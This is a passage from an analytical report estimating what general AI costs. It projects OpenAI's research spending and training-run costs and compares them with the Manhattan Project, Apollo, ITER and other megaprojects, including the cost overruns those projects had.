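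| 2025 | $19.2 billion | Accounts |
| 2026 | $35 billion | Half of $50 billion in computing, plus $10 billion for other research costs |
| Total | $67 billion | |

The growth rate for the early years is from 2024 to 2025, and the $10 billion is roughly what OpenAI spent on research other than computing in 2025. The 2026 figure may be too low. OpenAI's expenses were about $17 billion in the second quarter and $21 billion in the third. If research takes the same share of expenses as in 2025, research spending for the year will be about $40 billion. A reasonable range for the whole programme is $65 billion to $75 billion.

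If general AI arrived with the models of 2026, OpenAI spent about $67 billion to reach it. That is nearly five times the $14 billion of research computing used above to judge the older forecasts, because it also includes salaries and another year of rapid growth. If general AI arrived with the early language models, as Agüera y Arcas believes, it cost less than $5 billion.

The total leaves out much that OpenAI needed but did not pay for. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Universities trained most of the staff, Nvidia spent decades developing its chips, and millions of people wrote the text the models learned from. Anyone repeating the work today could also use all of this for free or at the market price, so a budget for a new project should leave it out, but an estimate of what general AI cost the world should include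 it.

The total cost to the world also includes what rival companies spend, even when they repeat one another's experiments. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 times as much computing as OpenAI alone. If their research spending is in the same proportion, the five have spent about $235 billion. This figure excludes Chinese developers and all the companies that gave up.

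### Projecting the bill

A $1 billion training run in 2027 is a reasonable starting point for projecting costs, as it lies between the record in Epoch AI's database and the estimate from OpenAI's budget. If costs then grow 3.5-fold a year, the largest run would cost about $12 billion in 2029 and $150 billion in 2031. At ten times the cost of the largest run, a single company's research computing would cost $1.5 trillion in 2031, more than 1 per cent of the world's yearly output.

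Small differences in the growth rate have large effects:

| Yearly growth | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (Epoch AI's trend) | $1 billion | $12 billion | $43 billion | $150 billion |
| 2.5-fold | $1 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion | $39 billion |
| Twofold (the record since GPT-4) | $1 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |

The middle row is based on a limit to how long training runs can get. Part of the 3.5-fold growth comes from longer runs, and Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods keep appearing in the meantime. On the present trend, developers will reach that limit in about 2027. If runs then stop getting longer, growth will fall to 2.5-fold unless companies add chips faster to compensate.

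The contracts that companies have signed also support the lower rows. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030, or about $190 billion a year. If half goes to research and a tenth of that to final runs, OpenAI will spend an average of about $9 billion a year on final runs. Anthropic expects to incur about $448 billion of its commitments before 2031, or about $5 billion a year for final runs on the same assumptions. On those assumptions, a company that did a single $43 billion run in 2030 would spend $860 billion on computing that year, more than OpenAI has committed for the entire period. Companies can sign more contracts, but they have already assumed very rapid growth in signing these.

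OpenAI's commitments also give a rough total for a later finishing date. If half of the $750 billion pays for research computing and other research costs stay at $10 billion a year, the programme will have cost about $480 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the cost of an exponentially growing programme falls in its last years, so the finishing date affects the total more than the company's spending so far does.

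### Chips, power and missing ideas

The supply of chips limits the faster projection. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI. If half of that went to research, research used about 6 per cent of the world's total. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock of chips grew at that rate and OpenAI's research computing grew fivefold a year, like the computing in frontier runs, research's share of the total would double every year. By the end of 2029, OpenAI's research would need nearly every AI chip in the world, leaving almost none for its customers or rivals.

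Electricity use leads to a similar conclusion. OpenAI's computing drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that tripled every year for another five years, it would reach about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States.

These limits are unlikely to affect the next run or two. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If an H100 cost $2 an hour in 2024 and chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, using all of Hyperion for four months would cost about $5 billion. Under the steepest projection, a run in 2028 would cost $3.5 billion, so Hyperion could handle it. But a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so anyone planning a much larger run for 2029 would have to start construction in 2027.

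Another objection is that spending more on larger training runs may not lead to general AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence because he thinks language models lack something essential. The company is trying to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. If he is right, the figures in the table are only the costs of ever larger language models and don't tell us what general AI would cost. It could cost less if the new method needs few machines, or the cost could be impossible to estimate, as it was for McCarthy when he gave his range of five to five hundred years.

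Recent progress gives some support to both sides. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. A new idea more than doubled the rate of progress, which fits LeCun's argument, but it came from an established developer and built on existing language models. About nine tenths of research computing goes on work other than final training runs, so the big programmes are already paying for a search for ideas, though LeCun is betting that they are searching in the wrong place.

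### Why the frontier costs more while each ability costs less

AI companies' spending is growing even though the price of AI is falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which is within the range of the earlier estimates above. Customers benefit directly, as price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

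That figure is for running a model. The cost of training one to a fixed level of performance falls more slowly, by about 4.5-fold a year if algorithms improve threefold a year, as assumed for the brain anchors, and chips improve 1.49-fold a year, Epoch AI's newer rate. A model that costs $1 billion to train in 2027 would then cost about $50 million in 2029 and $2.5 million in 2031. Running costs fall faster partly because a developer can train a small, cheap model to imitate a large one. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

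The leading companies put these savings toward a more capable model, and then add more money, because customers move quickly to whichever model is best. Spending grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 4.5 times as much effective computing as the year before, so the effective computing in the largest run grows about 11-fold a year. The extra money contributes less to that growth than the increase in what each dollar buys.

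As a result, a system that looks unaffordable now may be built later for much less than it would cost now. Suppose that general AI would need a $1 trillion training run with the chips and algorithms of 2027, a thousand times the largest budget. By 2030 the same run would cost about $11 billion, and the largest budget would have grown to $16 billion, enough to cover it. No developer would ever pay $1 trillion for the run, though the one that built the system would spend over $100 billion on research computing that year, including experiments.

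The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which depends on companies paying for experiments. If every developer waited for the price to fall, it would fall much more slowly, but a single developer can gain by waiting as long as others keep spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet developers with far less computing have stayed close behind the leaders on some tests. A buyer willing to wait until two years after general AI first appears could budget about a twentieth of the original price for the final training run, plus the cost of any experiments it could not copy.

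## Comparing an estimate with government megaprojects

A sum such as $480 billion, the projected cost of OpenAI's programme to the end of 2030, is easier to judge next to something a country has already paid for. People usually compare such sums with the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Both are megaprojects, single undertakings that cost billions of dollars and take years.

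Comparisons between AI and government megaprojects often go wrong because the figures cover different things. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion of investment in AI since 2013 with about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo. The AI figure covers more than a decade of worldwide investment in every kind of AI, while each of the others covers one government's spending on a single goal. OpenAI's programme is closer to a single project, and its cost of about $67 billion to the end of 2026 is about 4% of the $1.6 trillion.

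### Scope, period and money

A cost comparison has to match the scope of the two projects. For an AI company, that means using the cost of the programme rather than the company's total spending. A megaproject's total also depends on what it includes. Some accounts give $19.4 billion for Apollo, which is close to its direct costs alone. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* adds facilities, salaries and overhead to reach $25.8 billion. Including the Gemini flights and the robotic probes that prepared for Apollo brings the total to $28 billion, and all of NASA spent $49.4 billion over the same years. An AI programme cost that includes salaries should be compared with the $25.8 billion figure.

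The comparison can also use either total spending or spending in the peak year. The total is the amount funders must raise overall, and the peak is the most they must raise in a single year. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, because most of the development work came before the flights. Projected spending by AI companies rises every year, so the peak is always the last year of the projection.

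The last choice is whether to compare projects in real dollars or as a share of GDP. Real dollars show roughly what the same labour and materials would cost today, while applying a past project's share of GDP to today's economy shows what an equal effort would cost now.

### The Manhattan Project both ways

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That is $30–36 billion today, adjusted for general inflation. The adjusted figure depends on the price index. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, used an index of production workers' pay because most of the work was construction, and got $30 billion at 2012 prices, which would be more than $40 billion now.

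Yet Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give a figure of $122 billion for a single year. That is 0.4 per cent of today's American GDP, the same share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

Both figures are correct. GDP was about $224 billion in 1944, so 0.4 per cent of it was about $0.9 billion, close to half of the project's total. That year's spending was about $15 billion at today's prices. The economy has since grown about eightfold after inflation, so the same share of GDP is now $122 billion. Converting each year's spending to the same share of today's GDP gives about $320 billion for the whole project.

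The Manhattan Project's cost in real dollars, $30–36 billion, is the relevant figure for a company that wants to know whether it could pay for a similar amount of construction and labour. A government that wants to know how large an effort the country has accepted before would learn more from the project's cost as a share of the economy, equivalent to $122 billion a year or $320 billion in total. The choice of conversion also determines whether OpenAI's programme looks larger or smaller than the Manhattan Project. By the end of 2026, it will have cost about twice as much in real dollars, but only a fifth as much as a share of the economy.

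The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the peak year of Manhattan Project spending, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944. The Brookings year is more plausible, because Brookings puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, which leaves about $0.3 billion of the $2.2 billion total for 1946. GDP was nearly the same in both years, so the choice hardly affects the conversion.

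### Apollo and the 0.8 per cent

The Planetary Society converts Apollo's $25.8 billion cost to $309 billion in 2025 dollars using NASA's index of aerospace costs, which have risen faster than other prices. The general price index that the Congressional Research Service uses would give about $190 billion.

In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier also asks what NASA would spend if the country devoted the same share of its resources to space as it did during Apollo. In a later version of the data, Dreier's answer is $655 billion for the 2020 economy. For a $30.5 trillion economy, the size implied by Berg and Ho's conversion, it would be about $950 billion.

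Berg and Ho put spending at Apollo's peak at 0.8 per cent of GDP, or $244 billion a year today, but that figure covers all of NASA. Apollo itself received $3.0 billion in 1966, about 0.4 per cent of GDP. NASA's share also depends on whether one counts its funding or the money it paid out. The Congressional Research Service gives its funding that year as $4.5 billion, less than 0.6 per cent of GDP, so the 0.8 per cent probably comes from the roughly $5.9 billion it paid out.

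Another error is to treat peak spending as typical. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that both projects cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year. Each reached that level only at its peak and averaged about 0.2 per cent.

| Conversion to today's money | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total, real dollars | $30–36 billion | $309 billion |
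| Total, same share of GDP | $320 billion | $950 billion |
| Peak year, real dollars | $15 billion | $36 billion |
| Peak year, same share of GDP | $122 billion | $122 billion |

Apollo cost about nine times as much as the Manhattan Project in real dollars and three times as much as a share of GDP, but spending on each project peaked at the same share of GDP.

Most of Apollo's cost came before its first Moon landing. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts spending up to that landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, should reach its first landing more than half a century later for about $105 billion, a little over a third as much. By contrast, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, so it is far more important to date an AI cost estimate than one for a Moon landing.

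### Planned and final costs

The Manhattan Project's first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, a fifteenth of its eventual cost. Few sponsors would tolerate such an overrun, but by February 1944 congressional leaders had given the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", without knowing what the project was for.

The International Space Station shows how an overrun can look larger when later estimates cover more costs. NASA estimated in 1984 that the station would cost $8 billion, according to GAO (1987), the US Congress's auditor. By February 1987 NASA expected development and operation to cost $19.8 billion. GAO's *Space Station* found that NASA's review still left out the cost of running experiments and anything other budgets would pay for. The estimate reached $38.3 billion in 1990, but that figure included shuttle launches and used a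 different year's dollars, according to SpaceRef.

The United States had spent about $75 billion on the International Space Station by 2013, including $30.7 billion for 37 shuttle flights, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG*. The total also depends on the starting date, since NASA spent $11.2 billion on an earlier design before restructuring the programme in 1993. GAO's *International Space Station* gives an estimate of $96 billion for the American share over the station's whole life.

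Four different figures for the cost overrun of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, are defensible. The original budget was 2.6 billion Swiss francs, and Physics Today's *CERN outlines plan to pay for LHC* reports that by 2001 the cost had grown by 850 million, or about a third. Only 480 million of that increase was for items in the original budget, an overrun of 18 per cent, according to Physics Today's *CERN grapples with LHC cost hike*. The final accounts from CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, show 3.8 billion francs for the machine's materials (44 per cent over the original budget) and 6.5 billion for everything, including staff and CERN's share of the detectors (150 per cent over).

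ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, still has no final cost. The United States withdrew in 1998 over a price of €10 billion, and a redesign cut that to €5 billion in 2001. By 2010 the estimate was about €15 billion. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* gives a later range of €18–22 billion to reach first operation. Scaling up the United States' estimate for its own share would have put the whole project at €44 billion. That figure was higher partly because American contracts cost more and the estimate included a 50 per cent reserve. The ITER Organization called it "highly inaccurate".

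In 2024 ITER's managers delayed first operation from 2025 to 2034 and added €5 billion to the cost, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. That suggests a total of at least €23–27 billion, though the director-general would not give a figure. The total could be higher, because EU auditors expect the new plan to add €4.2 billion to Europe's costs alone, and Europe pays for less than half of construction, as Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports. If other members' costs rise in proportion, the increase will be about €9 billion. The project was still following the 2024 plan in June 2026, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

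The Human Genome Project, which read the sequence of human DNA, is the exception. Its planners expected to spend $3 billion over 15 years, and it finished two years early. *Human Genome Project*, a page from the American institute that helped to run it (NHGRI), says most people put the final cost close to $3 billion, while an older NHGRI page says it came in below budget. The project had invested in better sequencing methods. It stopped at 92 per cent of the genome, and another group completed the sequence in 2022.

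| Project | Early estimate | Final or latest cost | Growth | Today's dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $148 million | $2.2 billion | 15-fold | $30–36 billion |
| Space station, US share | $8 billion | $75 billion to 2013 | 9-fold | Over $100 billion |
| ITER | €5 billion | At least €23–27 billion | 5-fold | $30 billion |
| Large Hadron Collider | 2.6 billion francs | 3.8 billion francs for the machine's materials | 1.4-fold | $9 billion, with staff and detectors |
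| Human Genome Project | $3 billion | About $3 billion | None | $6 billion |

The growth figures include inflation and changes of scope, so they overstate how badly the engineers misjudged the work, although funders still had to find the extra money.

### Where the three methods fall

The table below gives the earlier estimates as multiples of the costs of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The brain anchors give the cost of a final training run, so the table multiplies them by ten to cover a whole programme. The figure for a human emulation is an illustrative value within Schons's "tens of billions".

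| Estimate | Programme cost | Manhattan Projects, real dollars | Manhattan Projects, share of GDP | Apollos, real dollars | Apollos, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse emulation | $1 billion | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Human emulation | $50 billion | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| OpenAI to the end of 2026 | $67 billion | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Short-horizon anchor, 2026 | $80 billion | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
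| OpenAI to the end of 2030 | $480 billion | 15 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Medium-horizon anchor, 2030 | $1 trillion | 30 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A mouse emulation would cost less than the Human Genome Project or the Large Hadron Collider, so a research agency could plausibly fund one. Even the medium-horizon anchor, at its 2030 price, would take about the same share of the economy as Apollo did, so the United States has already funded a project as large, relative to its economy, as any in the table.

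Apollo's spending was spread over 14 years, but OpenAI's programme would spend more than $410 billion of its $480 billion in the four years from 2027 to 2030. That is about $100 billion a year, close to the $122 billion that would match the peak year of either government project as a share of American GDP, and it would continue for four years instead of one. A single company with several rivals would be spending this money. American GDP is an imperfect yardstick for such a company, since its customers and investors live all over the world.

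### Where the analogy breaks down

The Manhattan Project was mainly a construction project. Wellerstein finds that about 80 per cent of the money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them. That resembles an AI company's spending on data centres, but the plants made material for a bomb whose basic physics was already known. An AI developer, by contrast, uses about nine tenths of its research computing for work other than final training runs, much of it to find out what to build.

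Martin and Halina make a similar point in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They argue that the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. The $2.2 billion therefore paid for only the last stage. OpenAI's $67 billion likewise excludes the earlier research that made its models possible.

The contrast is only partial, because uncertainty also added to the Manhattan Project's costs. Its managers did not know which method would work, so they developed both uranium and plutonium bombs and built three kinds of plant to enrich uranium. The two largest of these plants cost about $500 million each. AI developers can also improve their systems predictably by adding computing power, even without a full theory of why this works. Martin and Halina's objection is strongest if general AI needs an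 idea that nobody has had yet.

They also wrote in 2019 that no AI project had funding near the Manhattan Project's. That is no longer true in real dollars, since OpenAI's research and development in 2026 will cost about as much as the entire Manhattan Project.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo can be given total costs because each had a clear end. Everyone at the first atomic test knew that it had worked, and the first Moon landing was just as easy to recognise. In its budget proposal in 1973, NASA stated that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money. General AI may have no such moment, because people define it differently and will disagree about whether it has arrived. Developers would also have reason to keep spending afterwards, to make the system cheaper or more capable. Yearly spending is a safer basis for comparison than total spending when a programme has no clear end.

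The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, so taxpayers paid the whole cost. AI companies sell their products while still developing them, and customers have paid most of Anthropic's costs. The total cost of an AI programme is the right figure to compare with Apollo's total, but investors have to contribute less than that. Depending on sales to fund the work is also a risk that neither government project faced.

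US government spending on energy technology, which the Congressional Research Service also examines, is a less famous comparison but fits this feature better. From 1974 to 2008 it came to $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than the $98 billion the same report gives for Apollo. The energy programme had several goals, some of them conflicting, and its results had to succeed in the market. One part, a corporation set up to support synthetic fuels, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. Energy research took only 0.1 per cent of GDP at its peak, and it never reached a point where anyone could call it finished.

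Chessen and Martell also think that general AI, unlike a bomb, will be useful in many fields, and they prefer Apollo as the model for a national AI project. Martin and Halina compare AI to the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece. If they are right, the total cost of general AI may be as hard to define as the total cost of electricity.

### How far to widen an early estimate

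Famous megaprojects are a poor guide to the typical cost overrun because people remember the successes and the disasters. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) provides the best broad evidence. It compares actual with estimated costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types, adjusting for inflation and measuring overruns from the final investment decision, when a funder commits to building.

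| Type of project | Average cost as a multiple of the estimate | Share more than 50 per cent over |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1.01 | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 1.08 | 4% |
| Aerospace | 1.60 | 42% |
| Information technology | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 2.20 | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 3.33 | 52% |

Information technology (IT) projects have a higher average overrun than aerospace projects but far fewer bad overruns, so the bad ones must be very large. If the other 82 per cent of IT projects came in on budget on average, the worst 18 per cent cost about five times their estimates. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) found that IT was the only one of the 23 project types whose overruns fit a curve with no finite average. In practice, a larger sample is always likely to include an overrun large enough to raise the average. The 1.73 average is therefore not a reliable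 forecast for a new project, which could run over by far more.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that projects made of identical, repeatable parts go over budget by less. They put solar power, electricity transmission, wind power and pipelines in this group, whose overruns averaged 12 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for all other projects. The gap is weaker evidence for their explanation than it appears, because the four types they chose were also the four with the lowest overruns, and there is no accepted way to measure how repeatable a project is. IT makes up about half of the other group, so its extreme overruns may account for much of the difference in risk.

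The idea is still useful for an AI budget, because data centres consist largely of identical chips and racks, while research does not. The invented company from the beginning planned to spend $4 billion on machines and $6 billion on everything else. If the machines run 12 per cent over and the rest runs 73 per cent over, the average for IT projects in the sample, the programme will cost about $15 billion. If the rest instead costs five times its estimate, like one of the bad IT projects, the total will be about $35 billion.

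No general AI project has been finished, so none can provide a better multiplier. Fusion power planners have the same problem, and *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes their approach. They collect records from fields with similar novelty and complexity, such as nuclear plants, space missions and large scientific facilities, and then raise their own estimate until the chance that the actual cost will exceed it is acceptably low. The standard includes the caveat that risks may not carry over from one field to another. An AI planner could combine records from IT and aerospace projects in the same way, with the same caveat.

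These multipliers suit a project whose funder has chosen a method and is ready to build. They are too small for an earlier estimate, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that overruns measured from an early feasibility study would be significantly larger. Their data also cover only projects that went into operation, which excludes projects like the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after its expected cost had reached $12 billion. For a method that nobody has yet shown to work, the cost growth of ITER, the space station and the Manhattan Project suggests an upper limit of five to fifteen times the first estimate. For Schons's $1 billion mouse emulation, that limit would be $5–15 billion, which is consistent with his warning that his budgets could be ten times too low.

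OpenAI's projected $480 billion needs different treatment because it comes from spending commitments, not from a list of the work that general AI requires. The company could spend that amount by 2030 and still not have general AI. The uncertainty is therefore about when the project will finish, and at about $100 billion a year, a five-year delay would roughly double the total.

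## Sizing a publicly funded general AI project

Governments usually decide what they can spend before asking what the money would build. Berg and Ho took the same approach in July 2025, imagining an American project that takes over the country's private AI computing and spends the same share of GDP each year as NASA did at its peak. They wanted to know what was physically possible and did not recommend or predict such a project.

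### From a budget to a training run

The project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in all. The calculation turns that money into one training run:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware budget | $244 billion × 0.8 | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Peak speed | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s |
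| Peak speed with shorter numbers | × 2 | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| Speed in practice | × 0.4 utilisation | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| A 100-day run | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The second step assumes that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year, so the third year's chips supply 42 per cent of the total. The fourth step assumes that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The result is about 6,000 times the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

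The assumed hardware price of about $45,000 per H100 is realistic, since it is close to the $50,000 per H100 equivalent at Amazon's New Carlisle data centre. The assumed utilisation is more optimistic, because it is above Denain and Wu's range, which ends at 35 per cent. At 30 per cent utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the same money would buy 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The schedule is also tight. Berg and Ho wanted the run finished by the end of 2027, so all the chips would have to be working by mid-September of that year. Without the third year's purchases, the run would shrink to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

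The $732 billion is closer to the cost of a whole programme than to the cost of a single training run. The run would last a hundred days, or 7 per cent of a chip's four-year life, so it would use up about $40 billion of the $586 billion of hardware. That leaves plenty of computing for experiments, but many of these must be done before the run, when the project owns fewer chips. Berg and Ho acknowledge that trial runs take time and may hold the project back.

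Cotra's anchors give a rough idea of what the run could produce. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2027, 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be equivalent to about 2.6 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 26 times her short-horizon requirement but less than a hundredth of her medium-horizon one. Even an Apollo-sized budget would therefore be enough to build general AI only if one of the lower anchors is right.

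### The electricity estimate

Berg and Ho checked their result by projecting Nvidia's sales, which suggested that the project could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They estimated that a 100-day run on those chips would perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although the utilisation and number format in the table would give 1.8 × 10²⁹. They also estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts.

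An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which comes to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip once cooling is included. At that rate, 27 million chips would need 38 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, which roughly halves the figure to 18.5 gigawatts. Berg and Ho then multiplied this by the 40 per cent utilisation rate to get 7.4 gigawatts.

That last multiplication is probably a mistake. A chip at 40 per cent utilisation spends much of the remaining time moving data or waiting for it, and it still draws power. Its electricity use therefore falls much less than its arithmetic does.

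Other estimates support the higher figure. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) assumes 55 per cent utilisation but charges for each chip's full rated power. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts a cluster of 100,000 chips at 130 to 180 megawatts, while Berg and Ho's method would give 56 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. The chips in a 2026 cluster may draw more power than an H100, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

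Clusters rarely draw their full rated power, so 18.5 gigawatts is an upper estimate. At 80 per cent of rated power, the project would need about 15 gigawatts. The $732 billion budget would buy only about 17 million H100 equivalents, which would need up to 12 gigawatts.

The correction weakens the conclusion that power would not limit the project. Berg and Ho pointed to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which is enough for 7.4 gigawatts but not for 12 or 18.5. Alternatively, they suggested enlarging a site already under construction by taking power from nearby plants, which they thought would need about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. For 18.5 gigawatts, the share would be about 10 per cent in Texas or 29 per cent in Pennsylvania.

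Construction time would be a bigger obstacle than money to powering the project. At an estimated $8 billion for 7.4 gigawatts of generating capacity, 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, under 3 per cent of the budget. But plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. A government could use emergency powers to have its own orders filled first, which would delay other customers' orders.

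Berg and Ho acknowledge other weaknesses in their calculation. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. The calculation also assumes that chip prices stay the same, although a buyer this large would push them up.

### What companies have done since

OpenAI's computing commitments through 2030 come to $750 billion, slightly more than the entire budget of the imagined three-year project. Woodward and Rogoyski report that private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, though not all of that money goes to computing.

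A single company may soon approach the project's total computing too. If Meta's Hyperion data centre has the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, as planned, a 100-day run there would perform 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the same assumptions, about a fifth of the national project's total.

Berg and Ho thought that their project would put the United States about two years ahead of the trend. A project that began buying in January 2027 would have its last chips at the end of 2029. Chips would have improved in the meantime, so the same budget would buy about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025. How far ahead that would be depends on how fast companies' runs grow:

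| Yearly growth in the largest company run | Companies reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fivefold (the trend since 2020) | Mid-2029 |
| Fourfold | Around the end of 2029 |
| Threefold (cost doubling, cheaper chips) | Early 2031 |

The public run would take place in early 2030, so it would lead only in the slowest case. An Apollo-sized budget on top of private spending no longer guarantees the lead. Pooling the companies' existing chips would help sooner. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, worth about a year of progress.

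### American plans and budgets

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI. It did not propose a budget. A programme with a budget of $122–244 billion a year could pay for a leading system, since OpenAI's research and development will cost about $35 billion in 2026.

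The closest program the government has launched is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Its supporters also compare it with the Manhattan Project, but its aim is different. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the Department of Energy leads the mission and wants to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade.

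The Genesis Mission's budget is far smaller than the comparison suggests. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Together, these commitments equal 3 per cent of one year's spending on Berg and Ho's project. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft allows about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said "we're limited", and by late November Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the mission.

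By Berg and Ho's formula, $1 billion of spending in 2026 pays for a 100-day training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times GPT-4's. The Senate's $468 million could therefore train a model with about four times GPT-4's computing, if all of it were spent on one machine. In practice, the Department of Energy divides the money among many projects. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 in the first year, including twelve larger ones chosen in October. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts those twelve awards at $159 million, or about $13 million each. Genesis pays for scientists to use AI and for equipment they can share, so its budget is not the price of an attempt at general AI.

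### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's AI gigafactories come closer to the equipment a general AI project would need. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each. Together the seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips, about as many as the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski count at Colossus 2, a single American data centre.

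The EU's seven planned AI gigafactories have a headline cost of €30 billion, with €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) finds that the EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

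Public bodies will promise to buy computing time once the sites open, rather than build the sites themselves. This gives the private owners a guaranteed customer. The EU can pay at most 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If it pays the maximum and member states only match it, the public will cover about a third of that cost and receive a share of the computing time in return.

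A site with 100,000 Blackwell chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 85 times GPT-4's total. If public bodies had a third of the site's time, the same run would take most of a year. Either way, the resulting system would trail the leading ones. EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to start work within 18 months, so most would open in 2028 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). If companies' training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest will have passed that size about two years before then. The seven sites together could train something much closer to the frontier, but the plan is to rent them to many users.

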